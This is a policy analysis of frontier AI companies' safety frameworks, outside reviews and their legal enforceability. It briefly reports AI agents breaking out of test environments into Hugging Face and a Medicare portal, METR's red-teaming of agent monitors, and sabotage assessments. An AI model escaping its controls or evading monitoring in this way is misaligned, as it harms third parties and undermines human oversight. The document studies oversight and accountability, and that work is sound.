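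Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives staff complaints that the company has broken it. This is an awkward combination, and Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make the decisions or challenge them. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff complain, anonymously if they wish, to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. Complaints about the officer also go to at least one board member.

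Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether these bodies advise or oversee, so an outsider can't tell who would have the final say in a disagreement.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal reviewers, usually with some outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The RSP gives nobody an explicit veto, except when the case rests largely on competitors |
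| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unnamed governance bodies | Unclear |

The table covers only the written safety rules. A company's board can normally overrule or dismiss its chief executive whatever the safety framework contains.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It must cover every public model, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must also cover any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

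Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next report, when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when staff begin using the model, so a slow assessment delays the deadline.

In the report, Anthropic sets out the dangers it considered, its test results and its protections. It must then assess the remaining risk from each danger, judge the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose missed safety goals and any protections that changed after the last report. If its case for going ahead rests partly on competitors' models, it must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI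 commentary, that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Anthropic may black out parts of the public version to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, and the policy allows other reasons too. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, which gives them a chance to object if the public version is misleading.

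Outside review is compulsory only when a model in the report has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model that could design a new pathogen would not need outside review unless the model had also crossed the research threshold. Anthropic decided in July that Opus 5 had not crossed it. Williams and Freund call the conditions narrow and conclude that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

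Version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026, gave the Trust a way around these conditions. The Trust can request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange it. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. But the review can be kept private. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report. He thinks it should next time.

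In a compulsory review, reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, with only legally required redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive has already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, so it ends before the board and the Trust consider the report.

### What one outside review found

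Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR to review several reports. For a pilot report in 2025, METR (2025) obtained extra non-public evidence and judged that its redactions were justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work.

The most critical review came in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model did too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to be informative, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

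METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 1%. Five of the 16 participants originally gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

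METR saw only summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But a company that questions only the people who gave alarming answers tends to end up with fewer of them. If some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR dropped the objection from a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

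METR also thought Anthropic had ruled out the wrong thing by focusing on whether the model could completely replace researchers. A model could greatly speed up AI research without doing that, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. This should worry people more than METR's conclusion suggests, because months of public use can't justify a release decision that Anthropic had to make before that use began.

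The terms of the review were also a problem, because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not veto the review or remove anything from it. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. Even so, a reviewer who knows the company can veto a report has a reason to soften it.

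Reviews of this kind also take a long time. METR officially began on 6 March and delivered its final versions 52 days later. For the August report, METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. By 5 November, 113 days had passed since the report's coverage date, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, which METR had tested separately.

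METR has also tested whether safeguards work in practice. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks. Such tests are a valuable addition to document reviews because a company can't fix the weaknesses they find by rewording its report.

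### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually worked on the companies' terms. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent testing of its models before release. The GPT-5 tests covered deception, hacking and laboratory planning, among other risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that testers who saw a model before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish. They could publish without approval only about tests they ran independently on the released model.

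On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a stronger arrangement and committed Anthropic to it. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI promised to do the same.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six people had received company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

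Anthropic still withholds some information, including customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers, and details of how its models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks about model design because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. These terms are a big improvement on the veto Anthropic held in the spring.

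So far only METR has these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level, so Anthropic can still block publication by a specialist in the danger it makes its firmest promises about.

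OpenAI's arrangements look more limited. The test of its monitoring lasted three weeks, and Apollo's project, which began in November, covers four specific claims about how a model was trained and how it behaves. Both are useful, but neither provides a standing team that can investigate whatever worries it.

Before the terms came out, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the plan would not work because METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for an accountant auditing a company.

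Amodei compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. It can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its examiners home. Six people also can't follow everything a frontier company does, but they could still make a difference. For example, a team inside OpenAI that was free to publish would have made it much harder to keep quiet about the break-in at the Medicare portal.

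### Grading the written promises

Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. *Identification* covers finding dangers, including unfamiliar ones, and *analysis* covers setting limits on risk and thresholds for action. *Treatment* covers safeguards and whether they keep working, and *governance* covers who decides and who checks.

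A framework could score 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (exemplary) on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
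| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
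| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is an imaginary framework that combines the highest score any company earned on each criterion. It includes, for example, G42's annual outside audits, OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The combined framework scores 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying practices that a competitor has already promised. This is easiest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined framework reaches 75%. In analysis, even the combined framework reaches only 39%, because no company does it well.

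All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. None scored above 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of danger, or on setting numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. No company defined the risk it would accept as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm.

The ranking depends on the weights. If we leave out governance and average the other three groups, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and G42 falls from third place to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but an evaluator that grades a document it helped write has a conflict of interest of its own.

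A more basic limitation is that the study grades only what companies write. A company could score well by promising an audit and then hiring a weak auditor, while a careful company that publishes little would score badly. OpenAI came second, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because if a company hasn't written down what it will do, outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

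The scores are also out of date for Anthropic, since they apply to version 2.2 of the RSP. Version 3 would probably lose marks for dropping the general promise to pause. It might gain some for outside review, because it promises that reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential. But Anthropic still had a veto over METR's spring review, which took place while version 3 was in force, and anyone grading only the text would have missed that.

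### Four disputes over broken promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a short form of system card, until April. Critics accused Google of breaking the transparency promises it made in Seoul. Google replied that the March release was experimental and that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing a model's test results, so it is hard to show a clear breach. But calling a release experimental doesn't make it safer, and a safety document published after the model does little for the people the model might harm.

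The complaint against xAI is stronger. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack, and the final version, which xAI published in August, left them out. xAI's safety adviser said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a model card in August. It could also fairly argue that the draft thresholds weren't binding, but a company that drops a threshold just after a model exceeds it should explain why. The tests were also of no use to outsiders while the results stayed private.

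In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the rule only for models that can also act on their own for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability.

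The Midas Project's reading of the text, that the cyber rating and large-scale internal use trigger the safeguards, seems better than OpenAI's. OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant, but it explained its meaning only when the rule had become inconvenient, and it decided for itself how to resolve the ambiguity. It could have avoided the dispute by correcting the wording before it rated any model High.

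The fourth case is Anthropic's own account of its first year under the RSP. Besides the late tests and the missing techniques, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without first amending the policy. It said the replacement tests were better. In another area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy described, and said its methods couldn't yet predict such a margin.

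These explanations are plausible, and outsiders would probably never have learned of the lapses if Anthropic hadn't reported them. But in three of the four cases, part of the remedy was to change the rule. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe, so it might have caught the late tests but would not have assessed whether the new interval was too long.

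### Reviewers who need to be invited back

In nearly all the outside checks described here, the company chose the reviewer, decided what the reviewer could see, and could decline to invite them back. Reviewers who want to return therefore have a reason to be lenient, and companies have a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. METR criticised Anthropic's report in May and still received much greater access in October, which is some evidence against this worry, but METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. We don't yet know what would happen to a reviewer who told a company, just before a major release, that its model was too dangerous.

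Relying on AI companies for income can further weaken a reviewer's independence. Anthropic says its reviewers should not, for example, depend "entirely" on AI companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Read literally, that would allow a firm that earns 90% of its income from AI companies. METR is in a better position than such a firm because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, although it would help to know whether any of them have a stake in an AI company.

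Anthropic's rules on personal ties are stricter. Nobody who works on a review, and nobody above them in their organisation, may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. The rules don't cover ordinary friendships or shared offices. The field is too small for a ban on friendships to work, but reviewers could disclose their friendships in every report.

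Taking the choice of reviewer away from the company would help more. The Trust's power to approve reviewers does this in part, though Anthropic still proposes them. Suppose Larkfield and three competitors each paid $5 million a year into a common fund, and an independent board used it to assign each company a reviewer for three years. A reviewer who criticised Larkfield would not lose income or access. Larkfield would have to let the reviewer publish without its approval, as Anthropic now does with METR, and could not end the arrangement early without giving its reasons publicly.

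Larkfield could still leave the scheme after the three years, and a company with something to hide might never join. A government would have to make the reviews compulsory to prevent either.

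## When a published commitment can be enforced

A reviewer who finds that a company has broken its safety framework can publish the finding, but only a court or a government can make the company pay or stop. People usually can't sue over the breach alone, because a framework isn't a contract with the public. Anthropic, for example, lists the RSP among its "voluntary commitments". A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still face legal consequences, depending on whether it hurt or misled anyone and which laws apply.

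### A framework as evidence of negligence

Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework that outside testers will try to get past a model's filters for four weeks before release. It stops the testing after one week, and the criminal then gets past the filters and releases his worm. The hospitals would show the jury the framework as evidence that Larkfield foresaw this kind of attack and considered four weeks of testing a manageable burden. That evidence is relevant to both the expected harm and the burden of precaution in Hand's formula.

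In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigator who advises companies, warns that plaintiffs can recast a stated commitment to best practice as a "self-imposed duty". She expects them to argue this way because no federal law defines reasonable care for AI. She recommends that companies write realistic policies and be able to show that they followed them.

Larkfield could answer that it had promised more than reasonable care. Courts generally let juries consider a company's own rules but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would penalise companies for setting stricter rules than the law requires. The hospitals would have good evidence, but the jury could still decide that one week was enough.

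A promise carries more weight when several companies make it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law, because American courts ask what practice is reasonable. Its main example is the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. If most frontier developers promised four weeks of outside attacks, the hospitals could cite those promises even against a developer that had promised nothing. But Stelling and colleagues found almost no numerical standards for misuse safeguards in the twelve frameworks they graded, so plaintiffs have few common standards to cite so far.

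Negligence suits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that the vast majority of viable claims settle before then. A settlement may compensate the hospitals, but other developers don't learn from it what their frameworks oblige them to do.

### Promises that others rely on

A company that voluntarily starts protecting people can sometimes take on a legal duty to them. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had kept a watchman at a road crossing, although no law required it to. One day he gave no warning, and a train hit a truck on the crossing. A passenger in the truck knew about the watchman and had taken his silence to mean the way was clear. A federal appeals court upheld the passenger's award of damages.

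Many American courts now apply a broader version of this rule to anyone who takes on a task that protects others and performs it carelessly. The victim must have suffered physical harm, and must usually show that the carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on the work. Larkfield's single week of testing probably made its model safer than no testing would have, so the hospitals' better argument is reliance. If their head of security had read the framework and put off buying extra protection because of the four weeks of testing it promised, an email recording that decision could be strong evidence of reliance.

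Few victims will have such an email, because few people read safety frameworks. Larkfield would also argue that publishing a policy is very different from posting a watchman, and that it had reserved the right to change the policy. Courts disagree about whether a bare promise is enough to create the duty, but Larkfield had begun the testing, which helps the hospitals.

A customer could avoid these difficulties by writing the framework into its contract with Larkfield. The customer could then sue for breach of contract without proving that Larkfield was careless.

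### Deceptive claims about safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misleads its customers. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was hurt, so it could act against Larkfield before any worm appeared.

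The agency has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy and security promises. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising stronger encryption than it provided. Zoom settled by agreeing to run a security programme and paid no fine. The agency generally imposes fines only for a second offence. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order about its privacy claims.

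On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, but the FTC can demand internal documents and compare what a company said about its safety tests with what its staff did.

The FTC would have a strong case against Larkfield if it told customers that outside testers had spent four weeks attacking its filters when they had spent one. The case would be weaker if Larkfield made a sincere promise and later withdrew it openly, because a change of plan doesn't make the original statement a lie. Larkfield could also argue that customers chose its model for price and quality and nobody cared about the testing. That argument would be more convincing if the customer were a student who wanted help with essays than if it were a hospital buying software.

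States have similar laws, and some let private citizens sue. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that the state's false advertising rules could apply to Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though Nike was answering critics and not describing its shoes. A safety framework is a comparable statement about how a company behaves. But since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Californian law must have lost money or property, which rules out most people who merely object to a broken promise.

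The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has promised nothing. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. This test is close to Hand's formula. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against the hotel group Wyndham, after hackers had broken into its systems three times. The FTC could therefore challenge a framework that Larkfield follows exactly, if following it leaves customers badly exposed to harm. The FTC would have more difficulty using this power to protect strangers whom the model harms, because the rule concerns injury to consumers.

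### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, mentions a "commitment to" AI safety and responsibility on its cover, but most of what the company tells investors about safety is more guarded. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages describe risks, including that models may develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The company doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will recognise which abilities to restrict.

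Under American law, investors who buy a company's new shares can sue for their losses if the registration statement contains a false statement about something important, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion, according to Tech Trenches, so the company has far more money at stake in such a lawsuit than in any penalty under California's AI law.

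Investors would have difficulty suing over a stated commitment to safety, because courts usually treat such language as too general for anyone to rely on. Anthropic's statement that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month is easier to test because it describes a specific event.

A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on this basis. They alleged that Alphabet had left its risk warnings unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' private data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned its models could gain access to other people's systems. Its models had already done so during the misconfigured tests. However, Anthropic had announced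 those breaches in July, so investors would struggle to show that it had hidden them.

Anthropic has warned investors that its safeguards may fail. These warnings protect it from investors' claims, but they could help someone injured by its models, because Anthropic can't easily tell a jury that a failure it warned about was unforeseeable. According to CBS News, Anthropic also told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm from its models.

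A more basic limit is that securities law protects the value of shares. Suppose Larkfield skips three weeks of testing and beats a competitor to market, and its share price rises. The company has broken its framework and put the public at risk, but its shareholders have lost nothing. They could sue only if the truth came out later and the price fell.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds another, narrow route to enforcement. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which a pension fund could easily afford. But the law protects directors who make an informed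 and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it, so a decision to weaken a safety framework because of competition would probably survive a lawsuit.

Ordinary shareholders also can't vote the managers out. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. An investor who thinks Anthropic has broken a safety promise can sell the shares, or sue if they have lost money.

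### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies mainly to large frontier developers. It requires each of them to write and publish a framework for catastrophic risk, and makes complying with that framework a legal duty. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

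SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company has to describe its approach to each topic, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or a standard for how well safeguards should work. A company could set its thresholds much too high and still comply.

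Large developers must also publish a report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill in 2025, the other main duties are to send the state confidential summaries of assessments of internal use, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

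It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident under SB 53. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure whether its agents could attack the assigned software, and nobody had asked them to escape. The better reading is that such an escape can count, though California would still have to prove deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Any report would go to the state, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to warn the operators of the Medicare portal.

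Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general has already sued OpenAI over incidents that include the Hugging Face breach, so developers can't assume the state won't sue. But the penalty is small for a large developer. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi, so $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue. The state could seek more by alleging many violations, and a court would have to decide whether a release that breaks a framework is one violation or several.

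### Which document counts

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, which may not be its best-known one. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this. It covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP has no threshold, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. California could not penalise Anthropic merely for breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

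Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the framework may still satisfy SB 53, because a company can describe how it manages internal use without promising anything specific. Such a gap would matter because many of the dangers of 2026 arose before release.

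SB 53 does apply to the other documents in one way, because it prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or how it manages them, wherever the statement appears. If Anthropic said it had followed the RSP when it knew it hadn't, California could sue over the false claim. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

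That exception would protect many doubtful statements. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim it later walked back. The claim was a debatable interpretation of events, and a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove an interpretation unreasonable than to prove that a company invented a test result.

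### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for a repeat violation. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. The attorney general can sue under the Act, but injured people can't. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which the other two states don't require.

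Congress could override these state laws, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on whether to do so.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it regulates the risks themselves as well as companies' published commitments. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to test those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU.

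A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to write and implement a state-of-the-art framework. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The company sets the criteria for acceptable risk, as in America, but European officials can disagree with its judgment. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

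Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, the 3% limit would be $138 million. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine based on the whole of 2026 could exceed $1 billion.

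| Law | Must a framework exist? | Must the company follow it? | Must it be adequate? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, on ten topics | Yes | No, the company sets its own standards | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Yes for companies that sign the code, while others may comply by different means | Yes for companies that sign the code | Yes, the company must assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever its framework says | European Commission, up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
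| American negligence law | No | No, but a breach is evidence | The company's conduct must be reasonable | Injured people, for the harm they suffered |

Illinois is missing from the table because its main addition is the audit, and an audit's value depends on what the auditor has to check.

An injured person can also use a violation of state law in a lawsuit, because breaking a safety statute can count as proof of negligence. The hospitals would argue that Larkfield was negligent because it violated SB 53 by breaking its framework. Larkfield would reply that it chose the four weeks of testing itself and that legislators never decided that length was necessary. A court might well accept that reply and treat the breach as evidence of negligence rather than proof of it. Even so, van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the risk of paying damages as well as official penalties gives companies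 another reason to comply, especially where regulators can't easily detect a violation.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Donald Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary and says it focuses largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

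The accord adds a promise of outside auditing, which several of the companies had not made in their own frameworks. It has no legal force, so nobody can sue a company merely for failing to appoint an auditor. Any legal effect would come through general laws. If a company falsely told customers or investors that an outside auditor had approved its safety controls, regulators could treat that as deception. If most of the signatories appointed auditors, an injured person could argue that a careful developer would have one.

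### Weakening a framework the week before a release

Suppose Larkfield is a large, publicly traded developer that has signed the European code. Its framework forbids it to release a model until outside testers have spent four weeks trying to get past the model's filters. On 1 March 2027, Larkfield replaces "four weeks" with "as long as Larkfield considers appropriate", and on 8 March it releases a model after one week of this testing.

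California probably can't penalise the release itself, because Larkfield followed the framework in force that day. If Larkfield had released the model on 26 February and changed the rule afterwards, it would have broken its framework and risked a penalty, although the danger to the public would have been the same.

SB 53 requires Larkfield to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Larkfield could therefore wait until 31 March to explain the change, after the public had been using the model for more than three weeks. A false explanation would be a separate violation. But if Larkfield wrote truthfully that competitors were about to release similar models, the attorney general would have no power under SB 53 to reject that reason. New York's law would probably add little, since it takes the same approach.

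The FTC would look at what Larkfield told its customers. If a sales page on 8 March still promised four weeks of testing, Larkfield would be misleading buyers. A 2004 case suggests that a company can face FTC action even when it publishes a change. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, had promised not to share customers' personal information. It later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the change to information it had already collected, which the FTC treated as unfair. Larkfield's position is better because its change affects only a new model. It would be worse if customers had already paid for a year's access relying on the old promise.

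Investors would have a claim if Larkfield had told them about the four-week rule, let them go on believing in it, and the share price fell when the truth came out. The European Commission could act whether or not Larkfield had misled anyone. It could ask for the test results, evaluate the model and demand stronger filters, because the EU AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk doesn't depend on the wording of Larkfield's framework. But Larkfield doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission might reach its view too late.

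In a negligence suit, changing the promise could leave Larkfield worse off than never having made it. The hospitals would show the jury both versions and their dates. The old version is evidence that Larkfield thought a longer test was worthwhile, and the timing suggests that it changed its mind because of a launch date. Larkfield would need records showing that it had found a better test, or had learned that the last three weeks rarely turned up anything. Such records might even make the change look careful.

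Anthropic's changes to its RSP before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 show what these laws add. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's main version history did not flag the removal of its early promise to define each safety level in advance, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed the removal. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Under SB 53, a company could still make a material change like this to its legally required framework and release the model, but it would have to publish a reason, and readers wouldn't have to find the change by comparing documents.

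### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

Larkfield's new wording is a problem for any law that only makes companies follow their own frameworks. The attorney general could easily prove that Larkfield had not tested for four weeks, but proving that it had not tested for as long as it "considers appropriate" is nearly impossible. More severe penalties for breaking commitments also give companies more reason to commit to little. A lawyer who wanted to protect Larkfield would recommend the new wording, and Och's advice to avoid purely aspirational policies supports the same choice.

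There is already some evidence that companies promise less when their commitments can be enforced. Anthropic's firmest promises about biological weapons are in the RSP, and Calvin finds that the framework Anthropic wrote for regulators is weaker. But OpenAI's legal framework is broader than its voluntary one in some respects. Companies also made vague promises before any state had a law to enforce them. For example, xAI wrote that it "may utilize" certain procedures. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for weakening the RSP.

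One approach is to set minimum content for published frameworks. SB 53 requires them to cover ten topics, including internal use, so a developer such as Larkfield can't leave that subject out. It can still write a paragraph on internal use that commits it to nothing, so these rules prevent omissions better than they prevent vague commitments.

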